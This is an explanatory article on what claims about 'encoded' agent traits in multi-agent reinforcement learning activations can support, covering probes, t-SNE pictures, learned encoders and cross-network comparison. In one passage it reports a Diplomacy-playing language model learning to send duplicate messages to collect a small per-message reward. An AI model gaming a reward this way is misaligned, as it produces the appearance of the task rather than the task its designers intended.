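# Reading agent traits from the activations of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

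## What a claim about an encoded trait says

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, act in one environment as teammates, opponents or both. Most modern agents use neural networks. Between input and output, a network computes layers of numbers called activations, which anyone who has the trained network can record.

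Some researchers record activations to find out what a network has learned about agents, such as whether its partner is fast or slow, or which role an agent plays. They tend to report that the network "encodes" or "represents" the property. This work is still new. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability "anecdotal" in the field and warn that methods applied after training often yield metrics with little predictive power. Part of the problem is that "encodes" and "represents" are used for several claims of very different strength.

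### The game and the network

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable stochastic game. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having a set of world states, a number of agents, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of the next world state from the current state and all agents' actions. Each agent has its own reward function and its own observation function, which determines how much of the world state it observes. In a game of tag on a map with walls, for example, the chaser's observation does not include a runner behind a wall.

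Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a mapping from an agent's history of actions and observations to an action, or to a probability for each action. The history matters because a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with access to the past. For example, the chaser has to remember which wall the runner went behind. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. With ten possible observations per step, there are 100,000 observation histories after five steps.

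A recurrent network gets round this by carrying a list of numbers of fixed length from one timestep to the next. Papers usually call the list the hidden state; "memory vector" is a plainer name. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, write the update as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at timestep $t$ and $h_t$ the memory vector. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ then gives the probability of each action $a_t$. Their agents cook soup with a partner in the video game Overcooked, with 128 numbers in the memory vector. Training rewards them for delivering soup and, in its early part, also for steps towards it such as putting onions in the pot. No reward depends on what the memory vector holds, so nobody has assigned a meaning to any of the 128.

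A designer can train several agents on separate networks or on one shared network. With separate networks, unit 17 of one has no particular relation to unit 17 of another. In a shared network the units correspond, but two agents with identical histories will behave alike even if their jobs differ. Terry and colleagues prove that adding an identity number to each observation removes this limit, so a single policy can reproduce the best policy of every agent. But because the identity number is then part of the input, a difference between two agents' activations may reflect only that number and nothing the agents do.

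### Traits and transient states

A trait is a property that an agent keeps across its episodes and circumstances (an episode is one play of the game from start to finish). Formally, the experimenter draws a value $z$ from a distribution $p(z)$ once for each agent and keeps it fixed. A transient state $s_t$, such as the agent's position, its current goal or whether it holds the flag, has a time index because it can change at any step. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction in its model of other agents, where an agent's action depends on the world state, a permanent variable $m$ and a temporary variable $m_t$. The paper calls $m$ the agent's character and $m_t$ its mental state, terms it takes from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018).

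Whether a property stays fixed depends on whose property it is. In one experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replace the partner halfway through a 600-step episode, swapping one who is quick with ingredients and slow at serving for one with the opposite profile. Each partner's speeds are fixed, but the speeds of whichever partner is present change at step 300, and the memory vector of the agent under study has to change with them.

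It helps to distinguish an agent's own traits from partner traits. An own trait belongs to the agent whose network the researcher records. If that agent has a network to itself, the trait can be stored in the weights and shape the activations from the first step. A partner trait belongs to another agent, so information about it has to reach the network through observations. Many systems have a component for modelling other agents; *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods that predict other agents' actions, goals and beliefs. A plain recurrent policy has no such component, so whatever it retains about a partner must be in $h_t$.

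If the memory vector starts blank in every episode, information about the partner also has to enter it anew each time. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, to recover the partner's speeds. At the first timestep the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on. Because the trace of a partner's trait in memory changes even though the trait is constant, the claim "the network encodes the partner's speed" is incomplete without the point in the episode from which it holds.

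### A game of tag

In an invented example, an agent with a 128-unit memory vector plays tag with one partner at a time. When the chaser touches the other player, the two swap roles. There are ten possible partners, each with its own fixed policy. Five are cautious and keep their distance, and five are bold and come close. The experimenter built the partners and knows which type each one is, but the agent receives no labels, and its memory vector starts at zero in every episode.

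Each partner plays 20 episodes of 200 steps, and the experimenter saves the agent's memory vector at every step. That gives 10 × 20 × 200 = 40,000 vectors, half of them from games with bold partners. However, the vectors come from only 200 episodes, and the trait was set only ten times, once for each partner.

Boldness is a partner trait here. Who is chasing, and how far apart the players stand, are transient states.

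### Four claims

"The memory vector encodes whether the partner is bold" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Some rule computes the partner's type from the memory vector better than guessing | Every rule fitted to some of the vectors does no better than a coin toss on the others |
| Stable | The same rule works for the same partner in other episodes | A rule fitted to each partner's first ten episodes fails on the last ten |
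| Not explained by circumstances | The rule still works among vectors recorded in matching circumstances | Among vectors with the same distance, roles and time in the episode, the rule drops to a coin toss |
| Used | The policy's choice of action depends on what the rule reads | Overwriting that part of the vector with its value for the other type leaves the action probabilities unchanged |

Readability is a matter of statistical dependence. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call it sensitivity and measure it, in the notation used here, as

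$$\frac{I(z;h)}{H(z)}$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the trait before anyone looks at the memory vector. For five bold and five cautious partners, it is one bit. $I(z;h)$ is how much of that uncertainty the vector removes. The ratio $I(z;h)/H(z)$ runs from 0 to 1.

Nobody can try every rule. Researchers mostly try linear ones, which add up the 128 numbers with fixed weights. If these fail, that refutes only the claim that a linear rule can read the trait. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view but needs a good deal of further processing before a linear rule could extract that identity.

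Readability is also easy to achieve. Baker and colleagues point out that, on the loosest notion of representation, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained one soup-cooking network with a single unchanging partner, so it never had to learn to tell partners apart. Their probes could still recover the speeds of new partners from its memory vector, though less well than from the network trained on many partners. Recovery improved as the episode went on. Most likely, a fast partner changes the state of the kitchen differently from a slow one, and the memory vector reflects that state.

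Stability turns a claim about vectors into a claim about partners. Because the network computes each memory vector from the one before, neighbouring steps of an episode look alike, and a rule can score well on left-out steps just by picking up what was peculiar to that episode. Mon-Williams and colleagues split their data by whole episodes for each combination of partner speeds, 16 for fitting and 4 for testing, which is the right kind of split for this claim. (It does not show that the rule would work for a combination absent from the fitting data.)

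A reading can pass both tests while tracking only something that correlates with the trait. Pohl and colleagues give the hypothetical example of looking for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green apples tend not to be. A response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness. They propose using apples that can be green when ripe, and testing whether the response still differs between ripe and unripe apples of the same colour.

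Distance plays the part of colour in tag. Suppose that bold partners are within three squares of the agent in 80% of steps and cautious ones in 20%, and that the only information the memory vector holds about the partner is whether it is near. Guessing "bold" whenever the vector indicates "near" is right 80% of the time, which is about 0.28 of the one bit in the measure above. The guess works as well in the twentieth episode as in the first, and averaging the vectors over each episode makes it almost always right. But among the "near" vectors, those from bold and cautious partners are indistinguishable, and the same is true among the "far" vectors. The experimenter has mistaken a transient state in the network's memory, whether the partner is near, for a trait.

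A researcher has to name the circumstances to be matched, because matching everything would rule out every partner trait. The memory vector $h_t$ is a fixed function of what the agent has observed since the episode began, so if that entire history is held fixed, $h_t$ cannot vary and no trait could pass. Map, starting position and time in the episode are easy choices, since the partner's type does not produce them. Current distance is a harder choice, because coming close is arguably what boldness consists of, and holding distance fixed could remove the trait along with the circumstance. But matching distance tests what matters here, which is whether the vector retains a record of how the partner has been behaving or only of where it is now.

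None of this involves the policy's actions. Baker and colleagues stress that an internal state can hold information relevant to the agent's goals, in an easily decodable format, and still go unused. Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality", and that the strongest evidence of use comes from changing the state directly while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. Their prime example is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons that prefer one direction of motion, and the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. The equivalent test in tag is to change the part of $h_t$ that encodes the partner's trait from its "cautious" value to its "bold" value, in the middle of a game with a cautious partner, and see whether the agent starts to play differently.

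Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the activations can be wrong about the trait, in addition to the requirements of information and use. If a bold partner spends the first fifty steps stuck behind a wall, the activations should indicate that it is cautious, and the agent should play as though it were. A reading of "bold" would be suspicious, because the agent's observations so far contain little to support it and the information has probably leaked in some other way.

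The order of the four claims is partly a convention. Pohl and colleagues see no fixed order for testing claims like these, and Baker and colleagues deny that their more demanding notions of representation are more correct. For traits, though, researchers still need to match circumstances even when an intervention succeeds. If the overwritten part of the vector held distance rather than the trait, the agent would also change its play, and the experiment would show that the policy uses distance.

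### The two-colour picture

Suppose the experimenter compresses the 40,000 vectors into a projection, a picture in which each vector becomes one point, and colours the points blue for cautious partners and orange for bold ones. Two clouds appear, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. This picture alone does not show that the agent has learned that there are two kinds of partner, or that it adapts its play to each kind.

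The picture can show readability. If the colours separate, the vectors in these recordings differ by type. It can't show stability, because a single colour merges five partners and a hundred episodes. The orange cloud might be five partners thoroughly mixed, or separate episodes that happen to lie on the same side. The clouds could equally correspond to "near" and "far", with the colours separating because bold partners are usually near. The picture also doesn't show the agent's actions.

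Mixed colours would not have refuted even the claim that the trait is readable. Projecting 128 dimensions onto two loses information, and the trait may lie in what was lost.

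## What researchers have concluded from activation pictures

In the tag example, each point was a memory vector from the agent that was playing. In most published pictures that separate agents, the points come from a second network that never plays. Researchers train this network to describe players from recordings of their games. The vector it produces for an agent or an episode is called a learned embedding.

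Plots of a policy's activations and of a learned encoder's embeddings can look identical, but they support different conclusions. Reward shapes a policy's activations, so information about a partner tends to stay in them if it helps the agent score or is correlated with something that does. An encoder can be trained directly to represent information about the partner. If partners form clusters in its embedding, the recordings contain enough information to tell them apart, but the playing agent may not be able to do so.

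### Moments in Capture the Flag

One early picture of a policy's own activations comes from *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), in which Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by carrying the opponents' flag home while their own flag is safe there. If an opponent tags the carrier, the carrier reappears at base after a delay, and the dropped flag is "stray" until somebody touches it. The agents played from screen pixels, on maps that changed from game to game. Thirty of them trained together for about 450,000 games, and in a tournament on new maps they won more often than strong human players.

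Each agent's network has two recurrent parts, one that updates at every step and one that updates every several steps. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded the memory vectors of both parts during play and projected them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. They coloured each point by the combination of flag status, the type of room the agent was in and whether it was waiting to reappear at that moment. Points of the same colour clustered. The paper concludes that nearby regions of the agent's internal representation correspond to the same high-level game state.

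Each of these properties is a temporary state. The picture also shows only one agent's activations, so that agent's own traits are the same at every point and could not have produced any clusters. A teammate's traits could have produced clusters, but the points would have to be coloured by teammate to show this.

The stronger evidence comes from probes. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and posed each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. This gave 200 features, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" They fitted a logistic regression, a linear rule that outputs a probability, to predict each feature from the memory vectors. They used 4.5 million game situations and tested each rule on episodes left out of the fitting.

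Each rule's score is its AUCROC, the probability that it gives a higher output to a random moment when the answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no, so guessing scores 50%. For "both flags are stray", the full agent reached 91%, and an agent trained only against copies of itself reached 70%.

So a linear rule can read this fact more accurately from the full agent's memory vector. The comparison doesn't show why, because the two agents differ in architecture, reward and the opponents they trained against. Jaderberg and colleagues also ran the probes on an untrained network with random weights. This comparison is more useful for judging what training added, because players can see their flag status on the screen, and even a random recurrent network may carry traces of its recent input.

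The paper describes this knowledge as emerging "purely through RL-based training", since nobody trained the agents on the 200 questions. That description is fair, but the agents also trained on auxiliary tasks, including predicting reward. Their reward came from game events such as picking up, returning and capturing flags, so it's not surprising that flags are prominent in their memory.

Some facts could be read from a single unit. For a given feature, Jaderberg and colleagues searched 100 recorded episodes for the unit and threshold that best separated moments with the feature from moments without it. They called a unit "distinctly selective" if its threshold classified more than 97% of the 450,000 steps correctly. One unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many units after 45,000 games of training but was concentrated in one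 by around 200,000.

Accuracy can mislead here, because if a situation occurs in 2% of steps, a rule that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. For this reason, the paper also plots how the selected units' activations are distributed in each situation. The unit tracks whether the teammate has the flag right now, so calling it a "teammate neuron" would wrongly suggest that it is evidence of a partner trait. A clumsy teammate and a skilful one would activate it equally while carrying the flag.

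### Clusters made from behaviour

The same paper reports 32 behaviour clusters, with names such as "opponent base camping" (waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear) and "home base defence". The clusters did not come from the activations, although one of the paper's figures marks where three of these behaviours fall in the t-SNE picture.

To identify behaviours, Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 binary features taken from the game engine, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate. They then trained a variational autoencoder on the clips, in which an encoder network compresses each clip to a short vector and a decoder network learns to rebuild the clip from that vector. They fitted a mixture of 32 Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the vectors and treated each one as a behaviour,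 so their choice of 32 fixed the number of behaviours.

The researchers counted how often each agent showed each behaviour over thousands of episodes and called the result a behavioural fingerprint. This is the closest the study comes to describing a trait, because the fingerprint averages over an agent's games. It doesn't require activations, so the researchers could also compute it for human players, and they found that human play most resembled that of the full agent after 200,000 games. They observed base camping only in agents with the two-speed memory. These findings are based on behaviour, so they would hold even if the t-SNE picture had shown no clusters.

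*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) explicitly separates the analysis of behaviour from activations. Its method, MOHBA, uses only recorded games and needs no access to the policies or their memory vectors. It learns one vector for the joint behaviour of all the agents in an episode and one for each agent, and it trains these vectors to account for the agents' actions. Researchers can then look for clusters at either level to see which kinds of team play occur and which individual behaviours make up each kind.

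One test of MOHBA used hide-and-seek, a game in which OpenAI had earlier trained teams of hiders and seekers that learned to move boxes and ramps to their advantage. MOHBA could separate policies from that work by their behaviour. However, two policies can act alike while their networks store quite different information, and a method that uses only actions will put them in the same cluster.

### Encoders that learn to predict an agent

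An encoder can also be trained to keep whatever helps to predict an agent's next move. The observer network of Rabinowitz and colleagues, whose distinction between character and mental state appeared earlier, is built this way. It watches an agent in a small grid world, where that agent acts alone, and has three parts. A character network $f$ processes each past episode $\tau_j$ separately, and the results are added up:

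$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j} f(\tau_j)$$

A mental-state network takes $e_{\text{char}}$ and the current episode so far, and produces a second embedding, $e_{\text{mental}}$. A prediction network uses both embeddings to predict what the agent will do next. The training signal is the prediction error.

The architecture therefore separates trait from transient state. Nothing from the current episode enters $e_{\text{char}}$, so it cannot change during that episode. A plain recurrent policy keeps both trait and state in one memory vector. However, $e_{\text{char}}$ is a sum over past episodes, so its size can depend on how many the observer has seen as well as on the agent's character.

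In the simplest experiment, the number and sharpness of any clusters in the embedding would have depended on how Rabinowitz and colleagues generated the agents. Each observed agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities. At one setting, nearly every agent had a single favourite action, so the population consisted of five near-pure types. At another, most agents mixed their actions and there were no sharp types. The observer learned to make predictions close to the best possible for the population it had trained on. The researchers plotted its two-dimensional character embeddings directly, with no projection, and coloured them by the action each agent had taken most often, but they did not look for clusters.

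Later experiments used agents trained by reinforcement learning. There were several "species" of agent, which differed in how much of the grid they could see and whether their networks had memory. The character embedding showed clusters by species only after the researchers regularised it by adding a training penalty that discourages unnecessary detail. The lack of clusters without regularisation was therefore weak evidence that the observer had failed to distinguish the species.

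A recent study scores such clusters. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) build agents that cook with unfamiliar partners while seeing only a small window of the kitchen around themselves. The window is seven squares by seven in their main test environment, a game called Burrito.

The system includes an encoder that compresses a partner's observations and actions into 16 numbers, and a decoder that is trained to predict the partner's actions from those numbers. The encoder is also trained to imitate a "teacher" encoder, which receives what either player can see. The first encoder receives no label identifying the partner, so it separates partners only as far as that helps with prediction or imitation.

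Yang and colleagues tested the encoder on 12 partners that were absent from its training, with 144 episodes each. They used four scores to measure how well the embeddings grouped by partner. Two of them, normalised mutual information and the adjusted Rand index, measure how closely a grouping agrees with the true identities. A third, the silhouette coefficient, compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The new encoder did better on all four scores than two encoders trained without a teacher, and its partner clusters were more clearly separated in a t-SNE picture.

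This is good evidence that imitating the teacher helps, but weaker evidence that the embedding captures partners' preferences as such. The researchers created the test partners by rewarding or penalising particular jobs, such as washing plates or delivering dishes, then selected the 12 most diverse of 24 candidates. This makes clean clusters easier to get, though it doesn't make the comparison between encoders less fair.

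The partners' jobs also determine where they stand. A partner that likes washing plates spends its time near the sink, and an encoder that recorded only location could separate it from one that likes grilling. Moving the sink would help show whether the clusters reflect preferences or locations. But Yang and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each kitchen, so no single encoder had to separate the partners in more than one kitchen.

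The clusters are also in the encoder, a network that the playing agent never uses. The encoder's input is what the partner sees, which the playing agent doesn't have. After training, Yang and colleagues put the encoder aside and use only the decoder, to generate artificial partners for the playing agent to practise with. In one kitchen, training with the improved decoder raised the average reward from 163 to 182, but each figure had a standard error of about 10, so the difference could be chance. When the agent also had a dedicated module for guessing the partner's position and future actions, the improved decoder raised the reward from 183 to 249, a difference much larger than the error. Better embeddings therefore probably lead to better practice partners.

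The guessing module's output does reach the policy. Replacing that output with zeros changed the agent's actions and lowered its reward, most of all with partners who were often out of sight. This intervention shows that the policy uses the module. However, the researchers trained the module on labels giving the partner's actual positions and later actions, and blocked the reward signal from shaping it. The module's output also combines the partner's location and habits, so zeroing all of it can't show which of the two mattered.

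### An encoder trained to name the teammate

In *JAXAHT* (2026), the training signal is the partner's identity. *JAXAHT* presents a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met. The library includes a set of teammates for testing, and its developers wanted to show that these teammates behave differently from one another.

For each teammate, the researchers trained a "best response", a partner policy trained to score as highly as possible with that teammate. They recorded the pairs playing together and trained a recurrent classifier to identify the pair from both players' observations and actions. In a t-SNE plot of the classifier's internal vectors, with one point per episode, the pairs from a kitchen called Coordination Ring occupy largely separate regions. The researchers took this as confirmation that the teammates'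 behaviour is diverse.

Separate regions are what such a classifier should produce. Call its vector for one episode $v$. The final layer is linear and computes a score for each pair $k$,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k$$

where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers learned in training, and the classifier names the pair with the highest score. An episode of pair $y$ gets the right name only if

$$(w_y - w_k) \cdot v + (b_y - b_k) > 0$$

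for every other pair $k$. Each of these conditions puts $v$ on one side of a flat boundary. If the classifier is right about every episode, then the episodes of each pair lie in a region of their own, with flat boundaries between the regions. Training consists of pushing the vectors towards this arrangement. The picture therefore shows again, in a less precise form, that the classifier can do its job. Its accuracy on new episodes would be more informative.

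Testing on new episodes matters because a large enough network can memorise the ones it was trained on. For Coordination Ring, *JAXAHT* uses 48 episodes per pair for training and 20 for testing. If all the teammates were copies of one policy and all the best responses were copies of another, a classifier that memorised its training episodes could still place those episodes in separate regions, but the test episodes would be mixed together.

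Even high accuracy on test episodes would leave two doubts about the claim of diversity. First, the classifier's input includes the best response's behaviour as well as the teammate's, so two identical teammates could appear in separate regions because their best responses learned different habits in training. Second, a classifier can learn to place two teammates far apart because of a small but consistent difference, such as one cook always turning left on the first step when the two are otherwise identical. The distance between two regions is therefore a poor guide to how differently the teammates play.

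The picture provides even less information about what a reward-trained policy represents. Suppose the experimenter in the tag example trains a classifier to name the ten partners, and one of them always opens with a step to the left. Keeping that first step in its vector until the end of the episode helps the classifier name the partner, but it wouldn't help the tag-playing agent catch anyone. The classifier's picture could therefore show ten separate clusters even if the agent's memory vectors held only whether the partner was near.

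If a well-trained classifier with access to both players' observations cannot tell two teammates apart, a policy with access to less information is unlikely to do so. Separable recordings are therefore roughly a precondition for finding a partner trait in a policy's memory, so it makes sense to check for separability first.

Whether a policy goes on to represent the difference depends on the task. *JAXAHT* compares a plain recurrent agent with two methods that build an explicit model of the teammate. In a game about collecting food together, all three did about equally well. In Overcooked, where partners have to take complementary roles, one of the modelling methods did much better than the plain agent. The similar scores in the food game may mean that knowing the teammate is of little use there, or that the plain agent already learns what it needs without a special component, as the earlier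 soup-cooking study by Mon-Williams and colleagues would suggest. The classifier's picture cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because neither concerns the classifier.

### A second language model reads the transcripts

The recorded network and the playing network are even easier to confuse when agents are built on language models, because both are large language models. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and break them. They then gave transcripts of its games to a different model, from Google's Gemma family, and recorded that model's activations.

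To make these activations interpretable they used a sparse autoencoder. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Here $z$ has about 262,000 entries, called features. Training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given piece of text, and those that remain often correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Yan and colleagues added up each feature's activity over the text that the Diplomacy agent had written in a game and measured how it correlated with the stage of training. Because single features tended to be uninformative, they had a language model combine related ones into groups.

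One group that grew with training consisted of references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles, as the agent began playing the role of an emperor. Another group captured duplicate messages. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent during the game's movement phases, so it learned to repeat itself. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, although it earned no reward for them. A simple keyword search of the transcripts confirmed both habits.

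The researchers also tested whether their descriptions helped readers recognise the change. They showed language models pairs of short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which was which. Knowing the description made the answers significantly more accurate for 26 of 29 feature groups and 9 of 20 single features. Results for human readers were less consistent. A description about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some of the excerpts contained no foreign language.

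These findings describe the transcripts. Gemma's activations depend only on the text it receives, so the same features would have been active if a person had written the same messages. The study gives no evidence about which features exist inside Qwen3, and Yan and colleagues present their method as one that doesn't require access to the trained model.

The property they track, the stage of training, is also an unusual kind of trait. It stays fixed within a game and describes the version of the policy that is playing. But the main analysis covers one training run, and the stage of training changes together with everything else that changed during that run. A second analysis compares this run with one that failed to improve. Twenty features distinguished the two runs from about the sixth batch of games, three batches before the rewards diverged. Most of the signal came from whether the agent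 correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game. This could be a useful early warning, but the evidence is a single comparison between one successful run and one failed run, however many games each contains. The researchers write that causal relationships are "largely untested".

### The studies compared

Capture the Flag appears twice in the table, because its picture and its behaviour clusters come from different data.

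| Study | Recorded object | Training signal of the network that produced the vectors | Claim | Controls reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues, picture and probes | Memory vectors of a playing policy | Reward from game events, plus auxiliary tasks | The memory encodes the current game situation | Left-out episodes; an untrained network; a self-play agent |
| Jaderberg and colleagues, 32 behaviours | Two-second clips of game features | Rebuilding the clip | Agents and humans differ in how often they show each behaviour | Comparison across agents, stages of training and humans |
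| Rabinowitz and colleagues | Learned embedding of an agent's past episodes | Predicting that agent's behaviour | The embedding captures the agent's character | Best possible predictions, for the random agents |
| Omidshafiei and colleagues (MOHBA) | Learned embeddings of teams and agents, from recorded games | Accounting for the agents' actions | Behaviour clusters separate trained policies | Comparison with known policies |
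| Yang and colleagues | Learned embedding of a partner's observations and actions | Predicting the partner's actions and imitating a better-informed encoder | The embedding separates unfamiliar partners | Two other encoders on the same episodes |
| *JAXAHT* | Learned embedding of an episode played by a teammate and its best response | Naming the pair | The teammates behave differently | Separate test episodes |
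| Yan and colleagues | Features of a second language model that reads the transcripts | Rebuilding that model's activations with few active features | The agent's behaviour changes in describable ways during training | Keyword searches; judges with and without the description |

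## Recording activations so that agents can be compared

The experimenter in the tag example saved the agent's memory vector at every step. A real network has many other activations that could be saved, and the choice can determine whether two agents look alike. Some differences will also appear regardless of the agents' traits, because the agents have separate networks or play in different places.

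### Which activations, and from which policy

A game-playing network usually has layers that process the observation, then a recurrent layer that updates the memory vector, then layers that compute the action probabilities. Activations near the input mostly reflect what the agent observes, and those near the output mostly reflect its next action. The memory vector is the natural place to look for a partner trait.

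Many agents use a recurrent layer called an LSTM, whose memory has two parts, $c_t$ and $h_t$:

$$c_t = k_t \odot c_{t-1} + w_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = r_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $g_t$ is the proposed new content. The gates $k_t$, $w_t$ and $r_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, control how much old content the network keeps, how much new content it writes and how much it reads out. If an entry of $r_t$ is near 0, the same entry of $h_t$ is near 0 whatever $c_t$ holds. A researcher who saves only $h_t$ can therefore miss a trait that the network is keeping in $c_t$ for later. The gates show how the memory is changing at that step, not what it holds.

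In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's network has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before every move. They recorded $c_t$ after the third update and fitted separate probes to each layer. The probes did about equally well on all three layers, which they could learn only by recording all three.

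The layer and the choice of inputs can also interact. *PRISM* (2026) compares a language model before and after an extra stage of training by running the same text through both versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the two versions at the last layer was about 0.63 on maths problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia text. A comparison using only one kind of text would have shown either a large change or a small one, depending on the text chosen.

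The comparison also depends on the checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at some point in training. In Capture the Flag, the unit that tracked whether a teammate held the flag appeared only later in training. Two agents can differ in this way just because one has trained longer.

Two agents of the same design can have different activations even after equal training. In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023) trained small recurrent networks to keep track of their position on a ring of ten places, only one of which looks different from the rest. They trained each design 50 times from different random starting weights, then recorded 1,000 steps and plotted the memory vectors with t-SNE. For one design, the published plots show the vectors separated by position in the best run but not in the median run.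 Comparing the best run of one design with the median run of another would have mistaken luck for an effect of the design.

A policy gives a probability for each action, so the researcher also has to decide whether the agent samples from these probabilities during recording or always takes the most probable action. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), Keshari tested both rules on the same trained networks in a set of video games with computer-generated levels. In the game miner, the networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampled actions and 0.60 with the most probable ones, compared with 1.17 for random play. A researcher who changes the rule between training and recording may therefore record an agent that plays much worse, in places it rarely visits under the training rule.

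### Which timesteps, and what averaging does

Saving every step gives long episodes more weight than short ones. It also includes steps on which the agent can do nothing, such as the wait to reappear in Capture the Flag. A less skilled agent waits more often, so a plot of all its steps will contain more waiting points. Labelling these steps and analysing them separately is safer. Neighbouring steps are far from independent, so each extra step saved adds less evidence than an independent sample would.

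Researchers often average the vectors over an episode to get one point per episode. This seems to remove transient states, but it can turn them into something that looks like a trait. Take again the tag agent whose memory vector holds only whether the partner is near, and call its two values $h_{\text{near}}$ and $h_{\text{far}}$. If the partner is near for a share $p$ of the episode, the average is

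$$\bar h = p\,h_{\text{near}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{far}}$$

With $p$ around 0.8 for bold partners and 0.2 for cautious ones, the averages form two distinct clusters, but the agent never has access to these averages. They would support a claim about how partners spend their time, which the experimenter could have established without examining the network's activations.

Averaging only the steps when the partner is near avoids this, as does comparing vectors from the same timestep. For a partner trait, late steps are usually better because information about the partner builds up in the activations during the episode.

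### Why separate networks have separate coordinates

In the tag example, a single network produced all 40,000 vectors. Suppose the experimenter instead records the ten partners, to find out whether each partner's activations encode its own boldness. Each partner has a separately trained network.

For example, player A might have a network with only two units. At some moment its memory vector is (5, 0), and its score for the action "step back" is twice the first unit plus zero times the second, which is 10. Player B is a copy of A with the two units swapped, together with all the weights that lead into and out of them. At the same moment, B's memory vector is (0, 5), and its score for "step back" is zero times the first unit plus twice the second, which is also 10. A and B will behave identically in every game, but they look like two types of player in a plot of their activations.

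The same holds for any number of units. Let a simple recurrent network compute

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + V o_t + b)$$

with action scores $W h_t$, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. Replace $U$ with $PUP^\top$, $V$ with $PV$, $b$ with $Pb$ and $W$ with $WP^\top$. If the memory starts at zero, every memory vector becomes $P h_t$, and the scores become $WP^\top P h_t = W h_t$, exactly as before. A layer of 128 units has 128! orderings, roughly $4 \times 10^{215}$, and nothing in training favours one over another.

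If the experimenter pools the vectors of all ten players, each player's vectors will probably form a separate cloud. There are 126 ways to divide ten clouds into two groups of five. If the clouds are compact, a linear rule in 128 dimensions can almost always separate the two groups, whichever division is chosen. A probe could therefore predict boldness from the pooled vectors, but it could predict a trait assigned at random just as well.

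Real networks differ by more than the order of their units. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, 2019) compared thousands of recurrent networks trained on common tasks. The geometry of their activations varied greatly with the architecture, but the underlying dynamics, such as the states in which the memory settles, often appeared to be the same. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks solved one task in different ways, which appears to contradict the earlier result. It attributes the disagreement to the choice of tasks and to its own use of unexpected inputs.

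### Comparing networks that share no coordinates

One remedy is to rotate one network's activations onto the other's. Run both networks on the same $n$ moments and put the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per moment. Then find the rotation $R$ (reflections and reorderings count as rotations here) that makes

$$\|X - YR\|$$

as small as possible. The solution comes directly from a standard decomposition: if $Y^\top X = A S B^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, then $R = AB^\top$. For players A and B above, this recovers the swap and the two clouds merge.

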